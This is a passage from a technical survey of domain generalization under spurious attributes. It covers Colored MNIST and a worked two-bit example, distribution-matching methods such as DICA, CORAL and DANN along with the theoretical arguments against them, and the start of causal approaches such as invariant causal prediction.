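# Domain generalization from several training domains with a spurious attribute: the problem and its main methods

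## The problem: several training domains, one unseen test domain

Domain generalization means training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it also works on a source absent from the training data. The sources may be hospitals, countries, cameras or years. Work on the task goes back to about 2011, and much of it concerns one failure, in which the model relies on an attribute that correlates with the label in the training sources but not elsewhere.

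The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes one trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. This is a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports similar errors from a commercial tagging service. The service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For two photographs of cows at the seaside, "cow" was not among its five most confident tags.

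The main experiment in the same paper is better evidence than the three pictures. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Its error was 19.06% on new images from those ten locations and 41.04% on images from nine locations absent from training. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error at new locations was still more than double the error at the training locations, so the background is probably not the whole explanation for the gap.

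The background in the cow photographs is a spurious attribute, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes from source to source. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same everywhere. Medical images also have spurious attributes. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) mentions pneumonia detectors that depended on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals.

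### The formal problem

A domain is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. (Many papers say "environment".) A predictor f turns an input into a prediction, and its risk on a domain d is its expected loss there:

R(f, d) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) coming from domain d.

The training data come from a few domains. The goal concerns a much larger set D of possible domains, most of which nobody has observed: find the predictor f for which

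the maximum of R(f, d) over all d in D

is as small as possible. Both Arjovsky and colleagues and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, state the goal in this worst-case form. It suits a situation in which the next domain could be any member of D and nobody can say how likely each one is.

Most methods split the predictor into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. The classifier is usually the last layer of a neural network, and the representation is everything before it. Many of the methods differ only in what they require of the representation.

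The baseline for all these methods is ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the data from all training domains and minimizes the average loss. This is sensible if the test data come from the same distribution as the pool, but pooling discards information about how the domains differ. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The difference between the two percentages is the only sign in the data that grass is an unreliable cue, and pooling the two sets removes it.

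For each training example, the learner gets an input, a label and a domain label. It usually does not get the attribute, because nobody has marked which photographs show grass. It also gets nothing from the test domain, which separates domain generalization from domain adaptation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain adaptation as a setting in which the learner sees unlabelled inputs from the test domain during training. A domain adaptation method could therefore detect that beaches are common in the test photographs.

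### Colored MNIST and the two-bit example

With real photographs it is hard to say exactly how well the background predicts the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they set the numbers themselves. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and made Colored MNIST in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
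2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour in some fraction of cases. The fraction is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

The label noise in the second step limits any rule based on the digit to 75% accuracy, while a rule based on colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains. Colour is thus the better predictor in both training domains, but its correlation with the label is reversed in the test domain.

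A small network trained by ERM on this data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. A rule that used colour alone would score 85% and 10%, so the network performed much like that rule. The same kind of network trained on grey versions of the images scored 73.0% in the test domain, and invariant risk minimization, the paper's proposed method, scored 66.9%.

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, so everything can be worked out by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit equals Y with probability 0.75 in every domain. The colour bit disagrees with Y with probability β. Only β changes between domains; it is 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. Given the label, the two bits are independent.

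Under squared error, the best output for each combination of bits is the average of Y among the examples with that combination. In the pool of two equally large training domains, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. When both bits are positive, the label +1 has weight 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and the label −1 has weight 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the average is (0.6375 − 0.0375) / 0.675 = 0.889. When the digit bit is positive and the colour bit is negative, the weights are 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, so the average is −0.308. The other two cases follow by symmetry.

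| ERM output | Colour bit +1 | Colour bit −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit bit +1 | 0.889 | −0.308 |
| Digit bit −1 | 0.308 | −0.889 |

The digit affects the size of the output, but the output's sign matches the colour bit in all four cells. In the test domain the colour bit is wrong 90% of the time, so the ERM predictor is too. The next table compares the ERM predictor with one that uses only the digit bit, whose best outputs are 0.5 and −0.5, and with one that always outputs 0. Losses are half the squared error, following Kamath and colleagues.

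| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) | Wrong signs at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 90% |
| Digit only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 25% |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no sign |

The ERM predictor has a lower loss than the digit-only predictor in both training domains, and would also have a lower loss in any new domain where colour disagrees with the label less than about 30% of the time. Someone who expects only mild changes should prefer it. But if D contains every β between 0 and 1, the digit-only predictor solves the worst-case problem exactly, because its loss is 0.375 in every domain and no predictor can do better at β = 0.5, where colour carries no information.

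The example also shows why domain labels matter. Suppose instead that colour is the stable bit, agreeing with the label 85% of the time in every domain, while the digit bit agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 70% in the other. Pooling these two domains gives exactly the same distribution as pooling the original two, so no algorithm that sees only the pooled data can determine which bit is stable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally in *ZIN* that, without domain labels, learning invariant features is impossible unless the learner has additional information or a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

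### What changes between domains

Data can change between domains in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. For example, a new camera may take more night-time images, but any given image is still just as likely to show a bobcat. Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes while the distribution of inputs for each label stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. A spurious attribute causes a third kind of shift, in which the probability of each label given the features changes.

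The two-bit example has the third kind. When both bits are positive, the label is +1 with probability 96% in the domain with β = 0.1 and 25% in the test domain. Given only that the digit bit is positive, the probability is 75% in both domains.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that isolates the part responsible. They split the input into core features c, which are invariant, and attributes a, and apply Bayes' theorem:

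P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

For two positive bits and a positive label, the first factor is 1.5 and the last is 0.5 in every domain. The middle factor, which involves the attribute, is 1.29 at β = 0.1 and 0.33 at β = 0.9, and this change accounts for the whole drop from 96% to 25%.

A newer pair of terms cuts the matter differently. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider the features that do not determine the label and ask whether a feature value z occurs in both training and test data. Values that occur in only one of the two produce diversity shift. Values that occur in both, but with different label probabilities, produce correlation shift, which for discrete features has the size

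½ × Σ over z of √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ over y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|,

where p is the training distribution and q the test distribution. In the two-bit example each colour has probability ½ in both, and the inner sum is |0.85 − 0.1| + |0.15 − 0.9| = 1.5, so the correlation shift between the training pool and the test domain is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity shift is zero. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates these terms to the older ones by treating diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

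Ye and colleagues estimated correlation shift and diversity shift on existing datasets and found that most have a lot of one and little of the other. Colored MNIST has mostly correlation shift. The camera-trap images have mostly diversity shift, so the jump in error from 19% to 41% is real-world evidence that models fail in new places, but not particularly good evidence that they fail because a correlation reversed. The cow on the beach is an example of correlation shift if a beach counts as sand, which the camel photographs already contain, and of diversity shift if it counts as a new kind of background.

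### An unseen domain or a new mixture of groups

Papers on spurious attributes often treat two settings as one. In the first, the test domain is new, and the attribute correlates with the label differently than in any training domain. In the second, the test data contain only groups that were present in training, but in different proportions. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same attribute value, such as cows on sand.

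Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make a closely related distinction in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. They treat all data as a mixture of domains. In domain generalization, as they define it, the training and test domains do not overlap. For example, a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions change. They usually score domain generalization by the average error on the test domains and subpopulation shift by the worst error on any of them. These scores can differ a good deal. In their satellite-image example, a land-use model has an accuracy of 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Both kinds of shift can also occur together, as in this same dataset, where the test images come from regions seen in training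 but from later years.

The problem is mathematically much easier when the groups are known. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) allows the test distribution to be any mixture of the training groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its groups, so it can never exceed the risk on the worst group. Finding the worst-case risk over infinitely many possible test distributions therefore only requires comparing a few group risks, four with two labels and two attribute values. However, someone has to record the group of every training example, though not of the test examples. The paper is also the source of the widely used Waterbirds dataset and the group version of the face dataset CelebA.

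The two-bit example belongs to both settings, which is one reason people confuse them. Colour matches the label in two of its four groups and differs from it in the other two. Each matching group makes up 45% of the data at β = 0.1, 40% at β = 0.2 and 5% at test, while each of the other groups makes up 5%, 10% and 45%. The digit bit equals the label 75% of the time in every group and every domain. The reversal of colour at test therefore only reweights groups that the training data already contain, and a method that is given the colours can exploit this.

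The settings differ when the new domain changes the data within the groups (for example, through a different scanner), when nobody has recorded the attribute, or when a group is missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues list attribute values with no training data as a separate type of shift, alongside spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. It is the only one of the four that reweighting the training examples cannot reproduce.

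### Why some assumption is unavoidable

In the two-bit example, the digit-only predictor has the best worst-case performance because the set-up assumes that the digit bit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Training data can support this assumption only for the domains they come from. If D also included domains in which the digit bit disagrees with the label 75% of the time, the digit-only predictor would be wrong on three quarters of their examples, and the best worst-case predictor would be the one that always outputs 0.

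Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, also point out that no predictor has a performance guarantee if training and test domains may differ arbitrarily. They give an example in which low training error alone does not ensure low error in the target domain. One classifier has errors of 1% and 4% in two training domains and 49% in the target. A second, which uses only the direct causes of the label, has an error of 20% in all three. A third, which uses a single effect of the label whose mechanism is stable, has errors of 3% and 5% in the training domains and 4% in the target. Knowing in advance that the third is safe requires knowing which mechanisms stay fixed.

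Neither more data nor a simpler class of models removes the difficulty. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* for noise-free labels on an infinite set of inputs. For any class of more than two candidate rules, no amount of training data is enough for every way of dividing the inputs into training and held-out sets. With three yes-or-no rules, for example, at least two agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, no amount of data can distinguish the two rules, which may still differ on the rest.

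Unlabelled test data, which the learner does not have in domain generalization, would not be enough either. Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even with such data, a learner that assumes covariate shift still needs further assumptions.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that each method assumes its own kind of invariance between training and test domains, and these assumptions vary a lot in strength. Arjovsky and colleagues let D contain every domain produced by interventions on the inputs, provided that the average label given its direct causes stays the same and the noise in the label stays bounded. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) adds the condition that the training domains together include every value of the causal features. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) instead restricts the shape of the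 domains, and obtains guarantees for linear predictors when the inputs within each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

Assuming that domains vary gradually is not enough to identify the features that are invariant across all of them. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of domains that changes continuously with a parameter between 0 and 1. Training on all the infinitely many domains with a parameter below ¼ does not identify these features, because the domains can vary differently beyond that point. If the dependence on the parameter is analytic, so that any short stretch of it determines the rest, almost any two distinct training domains are enough to identify them, provided that there are finitely many inputs and labels and each distribution is known exactly.

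In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) make perhaps the weakest assumption, that some single predictor in the model class has a reasonably low error, say 30%, on every domain. In return, they treat the training domains as random draws from a distribution over domains, and require the learner to do well only on nearly all further draws, not on all of D. In the two-bit example, the digit-only predictor satisfies their assumption with its 25% error. But the guarantee excludes a small share of draws, which can include the domains with reversed colours if these are rare enough.

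## Matching feature distributions across domains, 2011–2018

Work on domain generalization began with a problem in blood diagnosis. A flow cytometer measures several physical and chemical properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements, an expert must pick out the relevant cells, such as lymphocytes, by drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots. Fixed rules work poorly because the measurements differ from patient to patient. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott treated each patient as a domain and asked how to label a new patient's cells automatically, given labelled cells from earlier patients.

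They assume that the domains are random draws from one distribution over domains, and aim for a low average loss on the next draw rather than in the worst case. Their predictor takes as input both the cell x and the distribution P of all cells in the same patient's sample. It therefore needs unlabelled data from the test domain, but only when it makes predictions, and it doesn't need retraining for each patient.

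The method uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two things are. The similarity of two cells from different samples is a product:

k((P, x), (P′, x′)) = k_P(P, P′) × k_X(x, x′).

A labelled cell from an earlier patient has the most influence on the prediction for a new cell when the two cells are similar and the two patients' samples are also similar. If k_P equals 1 for every pair of patients, the method reduces to ordinary training on the pooled data.

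Blanchard and colleagues proved that the method's average loss approaches the lowest possible for any predictor with these two inputs as the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow. In their experiment, the method trained on 10 patients and mislabelled 2.29% of the cells from 25 others, only slightly less than the 2.32% for pooling.

The two-bit example shows how the second input could help. The digit bit and the colour bit agree with probability 0.75 − 0.5β, which is 70% and 65% in the two training domains and 30% in the test domain. Someone who knew this formula could estimate β from unlabelled test data, reverse the colour rule, and misclassify only 10% of the examples, compared with 25% using the digit alone. But the learner has to infer the formula from the training domains, and two domains with 70% and 65% agreement provide very little evidence about a domain with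 30%. The guarantee requires many domains, including some similar to the test domain. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) compares the approach to in-context learning, with unlabelled examples as the context, and notes that earlier work had not established when it helps.

### Features with the same distribution in every domain

Most later work instead matches feature distributions across domains. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, transform the inputs so that the resulting features are distributed as similarly as possible in all training domains, in the hope that a classifier on these features will also work in a new domain. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, call this approach complementary to their own, which learns how the classifier should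 change with the differences between domains rather than removing them.

The algorithm, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), has three steps:

1. Represent each domain i by its kernel mean μ_i, the average of the functions k(x, ·) over the domain's inputs x. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, two different distributions never have the same kernel mean.
2. Measure how far the N domains are apart by the distributional variance, (1/N) × Σ ‖μ_i − μ̄‖², where μ̄ is the average of the kernel means. It is zero only if all the distributions are the same.
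3. Find a projection onto a few dimensions for which a certain ratio is as large as possible. The numerator measures how much the projected features have to do with the label. The denominator adds the distributional variance after projection to a penalty on complicated projections.

The third step is an eigenvalue problem, so it can be solved with standard linear algebra. Muandet and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new domains, and the bound grows with the distributional variance.

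DICA raised the average accuracy of a pooled classifier from 92.03% to 92.72% on blood samples from 30 transplant patients, with each patient held out in turn. Combined with the kernel of Blanchard and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 93.19% to 94.80%. These gains are small compared with the variation between patients, which had a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points. On voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, DICA had the lowest prediction errors, but the differences were not statistically significant.

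Muandet and colleagues assume that the relation between input and label is stable or varies smoothly across domains. They consider this assumption reasonable for blood cells, but say it remains unclear how to generalize when the relation differs substantially. A spurious attribute whose correlation reverses is one such case.

### The neural-network versions

With neural networks, the representation and the classifier could learn together. The usual objective is

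average training loss + λ × (distance between the domains' feature distributions),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In domain adaptation the distance is between the labelled source domain and the unlabelled target domain. In domain generalization it is summed over pairs of training domains. The methods differ mainly in the distance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two kernel means. If z and z′ are features of two random examples from one domain, and w and w′ from the other, then

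MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(z, w)].

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when examples resemble others from their own domain more than examples from the other domain. For two domains, it equals DICA's distributional variance up to a constant factor.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only the simplest statistics. Sun and Saenko introduced it in 2016 for domain adaptation. The version common in domain generalization penalizes

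‖m_i − m_j‖² + ‖C_i − C_j‖²,

up to scaling, where m is the mean of a domain's features and C their covariance matrix. This is cheap to compute, but two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still be different.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use a second classifier in place of a formula. This discriminator predicts from the features which domain an example comes from. If L_label is the loss of the label classifier and L_domain that of the discriminator, training looks for

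the minimum over representation and label classifier of the maximum over discriminators of (L_label − λ L_domain).

Training updates the discriminator to predict the domain better and the representation to make that prediction worse. Ordinary backpropagation can perform both updates if a gradient reversal layer is placed between the representation and the discriminator. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes this layer, which leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The resulting network is called a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

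The discriminator's error ε also gives an estimate of the distance between the domains, 2(1 − 2ε). The estimate is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. Ganin and colleagues justify the method with a bound from earlier theory, which, leaving out terms for the finite sample, reads

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + smallest joint error.

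The joint error of a classifier is the sum of its errors on the two domains, and the last term is the smallest joint error that any available classifier can reach. Training lowers the first two terms, but the last depends on target labels, which are unavailable during training. Much of the later criticism concerns how matching affects this last term.

### Colour passes, and so does the digit

In the two-bit example, the colour bit and the digit bit are each positive half the time in every domain, so a discriminator that receives only one of them cannot identify the domain better than chance. If it receives both, it can be right 52.5% of the time by guessing the first training domain when the bits agree and the second when they differ.

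Four representations are worth comparing. The losses below are half the squared error, as before, for the best classifier on the pooled training data.

| Features kept | Same distribution in both training domains? | Same within each class? | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits (ERM) | no | no | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| Colour only | yes | no | 0.255 | 1.305 |
| Digit only | yes | yes | 0.375 | 0.375 |
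| Neither | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exact matching rules out keeping both bits, and colour alone has the lowest training loss of the remaining representations. Matching therefore removes the digit, the one feature worth keeping, and raises the test loss from 0.985 to 1.305. No value of λ produces a representation that relies on the digit rather than colour. A weak penalty raises the test loss less, but only because it leaves the ERM solution almost unchanged.

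CORAL has the same problem. If the features contain only colour, they have mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain, so the CORAL penalty is zero. If they contain both bits, the covariance between the bits is 0.4 in one training domain and 0.3 in the other, and dropping either bit removes this difference.

Unlabelled test data would not help matching either. Colour is positive half the time in the test domain too, so a colour-only representation also matches training to test perfectly. The agreement between the two bits falls to 30% at test, which is the clue that colour's relation to the label has reversed. The method of Blanchard and colleagues can in principle use this clue, whereas matching penalises the difference.

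### Matching within each class

The obvious fix is to match the distributions within each class. Among examples with a positive label, colour is positive 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so a representation that keeps only colour does not match. The digit bit is positive 75% of the time in both. The only representations of the two bits that match within each class are the digit alone and a constant, and the digit gives a lower training loss. Matching within classes therefore finds the worst-case optimum from two training domains.

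With a small change, DANN can match feature distributions within each class: the discriminator receives the label along with the features, or each class gets its own discriminator. Li and colleagues proposed a kernel method, Conditional Invariant Domain Generalization, in 2018. *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis* (2019) credits it with the first causal analysis of domain generalization for classification that allows both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given inputs to vary across domains. The 2018 method penalizes differences between domains within each class and differences in the overall feature distributions after correcting for class frequencies. A third term keeps the classes apart.

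This fix suits domain generalization better than domain adaptation, because in generalization every training domain has labels. In adaptation the target domain has no labels, and methods commonly substitute the classifier's own predictions. If those predictions follow colour alone, all examples with the same predicted label have the same colour in every domain, so the colour feature again matches perfectly across domains.

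### Good features that matching discards

Matching can also reject a feature that is equally reliable in every domain. Suppose that positive labels make up 50% of one training domain and 80% of another, while the digit bit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. The digit bit is then positive in 50% of the examples in the first domain and 65% in the second (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Ordinary matching penalizes this difference, but matching within classes does not, because the digit bit's distribution given the label is the same in both domains.

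Matching feature distributions, whether overall or within each class, can fail when the frequency of the digit bit differs between domains. Suppose the digit bit is positive 50% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, and the label equals the digit bit with probability 75% whatever its value. Among examples with a positive label, the digit bit is then positive 75% of the time in the first domain and 92% (0.6 / 0.65) in the second. Both kinds of matching reject the digit bit, even though it is invariant, meaning that the distribution of the label given the digit is the same in both domains. Invariant risk minimization (2019) tests that property directly.

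Which kind of change is more likely depends on the data. When a disease causes the symptoms used to predict it, the symptoms among patients with the disease may well stay the same as the disease becomes more common, so matching within classes is sensible. When smoking contributes to a disease and one hospital's patients smoke more, matching within classes is the wrong criterion, because it penalizes using smoking as a feature if smoking rates differ between hospitals.

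### What the proofs establish

Two papers from 2019 formalized these objections, both for domain adaptation with one source and one target. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) start from a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" is correct on both domains. A representation that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1. The feature distributions then match perfectly, but label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Every classifier on these features is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one domain, so its source and target error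 rates sum to 100%.

The example is consistent with the bound behind DANN, because the representation reduces the distance to zero but raises the smallest joint error from 0 to 1. *DIRL* (2020) calls this failure cross-label matching.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for domains whose label frequencies differ. If the distance between the label distributions is at least the distance between the feature distributions, then

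source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)²,

where both distances are the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Take a source with 50% positive labels and a target with 90%. With perfectly matched features, the two errors must sum to at least 7.3%.

For two classes, a simpler argument gives a much stronger result. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both. If 50% of examples are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, its error rates in the two domains must therefore sum to at least 40%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the lower bound that matching algorithms are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions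 differ. That seems too strong for small differences, since shares of 50% and 52% force a combined error of only two percentage points. The extra errors are also easier to notice in domain generalization, because the training domains have labels and the errors appear in the training loss.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that matching can fail even when the relation between the full input and the label is the same in both domains and some matched representation allows perfect prediction in both. Their example is close to the two-bit one. Inputs have two coordinates, and the label depends only on the sign of the second. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target. Either coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains and allows zero source error.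 A classifier with zero source error has 0% target error if it uses only the second coordinate, but 100% if it uses only the first. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data don't show which coordinate to use.

They conclude that equal distributions are the wrong goal. If every kind of input in the target also occurs often enough in the source, a learner can reweight the source examples instead of matching distributions. Their bound on the target error therefore has a term for target features that are rare in the source, rather than for any difference between the distributions. A second term covers information that the representation loses and that matters more in the target than in the source. Measuring this second term requires target labels, but it is zero if the representation is invertible.

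Both papers test DANN on digit images. Zhao and colleagues trained it on four pairs of datasets. In each, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the lower bound, but ordinary overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. The test by Johansson and colleagues is more convincing because they changed the label frequencies directly. They used MNIST as both source and target and removed one digit class after another from the target. This should not make the task harder, yet DANN's target error grew steadily. When they kept DANN's representation and refitted only the classifier on target labels, the error was almost as low as with full training on the target. The features still held the needed information, so most of the added error came from matching target examples of one class to source examples of another.

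More recent theory treats label frequencies and features separately. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the risk on a held-out domain by the risk on the other training domains plus two terms:

Σ over classes c of |π(c) − π′(c)| × R′(c), and L × Σ over classes c of π(c) × W(P_c, P′_c).

Here π(c) is the frequency of class c in the held-out domain, P_c is the distribution of its features, and the primes mark the same quantities in the other domains. R′(c) is the risk on class c, W is the Wasserstein distance (the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other), and L limits how fast the loss can change with the features. A change in class frequencies therefore adds little to the risk if the model already does well on every class, and matching only has to reduce the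 second term. This is a good argument for matching within classes.

The practical loss in the same paper pulls each example's features towards the average features of its class in the other domains. The theorem connecting this loss to the Wasserstein term is weak because its upper bound includes the diameter of the feature space. No Wasserstein distance can exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold whatever the value of the loss.

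### Tests with spurious attributes

Kim, Jo and colleagues (January 2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested several matching methods on data with a known spurious attribute. Despite the title, all the experiments used a single source domain. The methods also had unlabelled target data, and ten labelled target examples per class for choosing hyperparameters, which is more target data than domain generalization allows.

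The table gives target accuracy in percent. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the spurious attribute is the background. In the face dataset CelebA, the spurious attribute is gender. The last column is for adaptation from MNIST to USPS, a set of digits from postal envelopes. This is an ordinary adaptation task with no planted spurious attribute, and it uses 100 unlabelled target images per class. CDAN is a variant of DANN whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions, and MK-MMD is maximum mean discrepancy with several kernels.

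| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | MNIST to USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source only | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 82.0 |
| CDAN | 46.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 80.8 |
| MK-MMD | 45.1 | 27.7 | 2.8 | 63.3 |
| CORAL | 50.9 | 31.7 | 1.7 | 90.4 |

On CelebA, all four matching methods did worse than ERM. On Waterbirds, only CORAL did better, by less than the 2.9-point uncertainty the paper reports for CORAL's score. On Colored MNIST, every method was almost always wrong. On MNIST-to-USPS, by contrast, DANN gained almost 19 points over ERM and CORAL gained 27, although MK-MMD gained nothing.

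Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to matching backgrounds, gender or colour instead of the features that matter. The two-bit example makes this plausible, but their design allows another explanation. Each dataset has four groups, and three form the source while the fourth is the target. Since each group has only one label, every target example has the same label, while the source contains both. Perfect matching would fail under a change this extreme even without a spurious attribute, because the classifier would predict each label as often in the target as in the source. In the MNIST-to-USPS task, by contrast, the unlabelled target sample contains every class equally often, and the domains differ mainly in how the digits look.

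## Causal prediction from several environments, 2012–2018

While some researchers matched feature distributions, others looked for variables that keep the same relation to the label when the domain changes. According to the theory of causality, the direct causes of the label have this property, provided that nothing interferes with the label itself.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation gives the value of a variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Take a system of three variables:

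X1 = noise

Y = X1 + noise

X2 = Y + noise

X1 might be exposure to smoke, Y the severity of a lung disease, and X2 the amount of coughing. The three noise terms are independent of one another. The equations describe causation in one direction only, so less smoke leads to a milder disease and less coughing, but a cough medicine that lowers X2 does not change the disease.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. It may fix a variable at some value, or only change its noise or how strongly it depends on its causes. If all domains come from the same system under different interventions, and none replaces the equation for Y, then the distribution of Y given X1 is the same in every domain. The distribution of Y given X2 can change. For example, if people in one domain take cough medicine, the same amount of coughing indicates a more severe disease there.

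This argument works only with all the direct causes, and indirect causes can't replace them. If smoke causes the disease only through tar in the lungs, a treatment that removes tar changes the relation between smoke and disease but not the relation between tar and disease. A hidden variable that affects both the disease and one of its causes can also invalidate the argument.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

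In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. For example, the basic process of splicing genetic transcripts may be much the same in different species, even though their genomes differ.

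If the input causes the label, a change in the distribution of inputs is no reason to expect a change in the distribution of the label given the input, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Extra unlabelled inputs do not help to learn this conditional distribution, because the distribution of inputs contains no information about it.

In many tasks, the label causes the input instead. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a classifier that reads the digit predicts a cause from its effect. The distribution of images given the label is then stable, while the probability of a label given the image depends on how common each label is. Suppose that in the two-bit example the label causes the digit bit, which matches the label 75% of the time. If half the labels are positive, a positive digit bit means a 75% chance of a positive label, but if 80% are positive, the chance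 is 92%. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling the input given the label and then applying Bayes' theorem. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) argues that generalizing beyond the training distribution is often difficult in this direction, and proposes checking an ordinary classifier's answers against a causal model.

In Colored MNIST, the label is generated from the handwritten digit, not from what the writer intended, and the colour is generated from the label. The digit, label and colour therefore have the same causal order as X1, Y and X2.

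### Invariant causal prediction

In most datasets nobody knows which inputs are causes and which are effects. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use invariance to find out. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the input variables, including the empty one, regress the label on that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted labels) are the same in all domains. Accept the subset unless the test finds a significant difference at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
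3. Return the variables that belong to every accepted subset.

The test has two versions. The first fits the regression on all domains except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining domain are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals across domains.

If S* is the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that the method returns, then

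P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The method includes a false cause with probability at most α, because S* passes a valid test with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, the intersection contains only members of S*. The guarantee therefore holds however many subsets the method tests.

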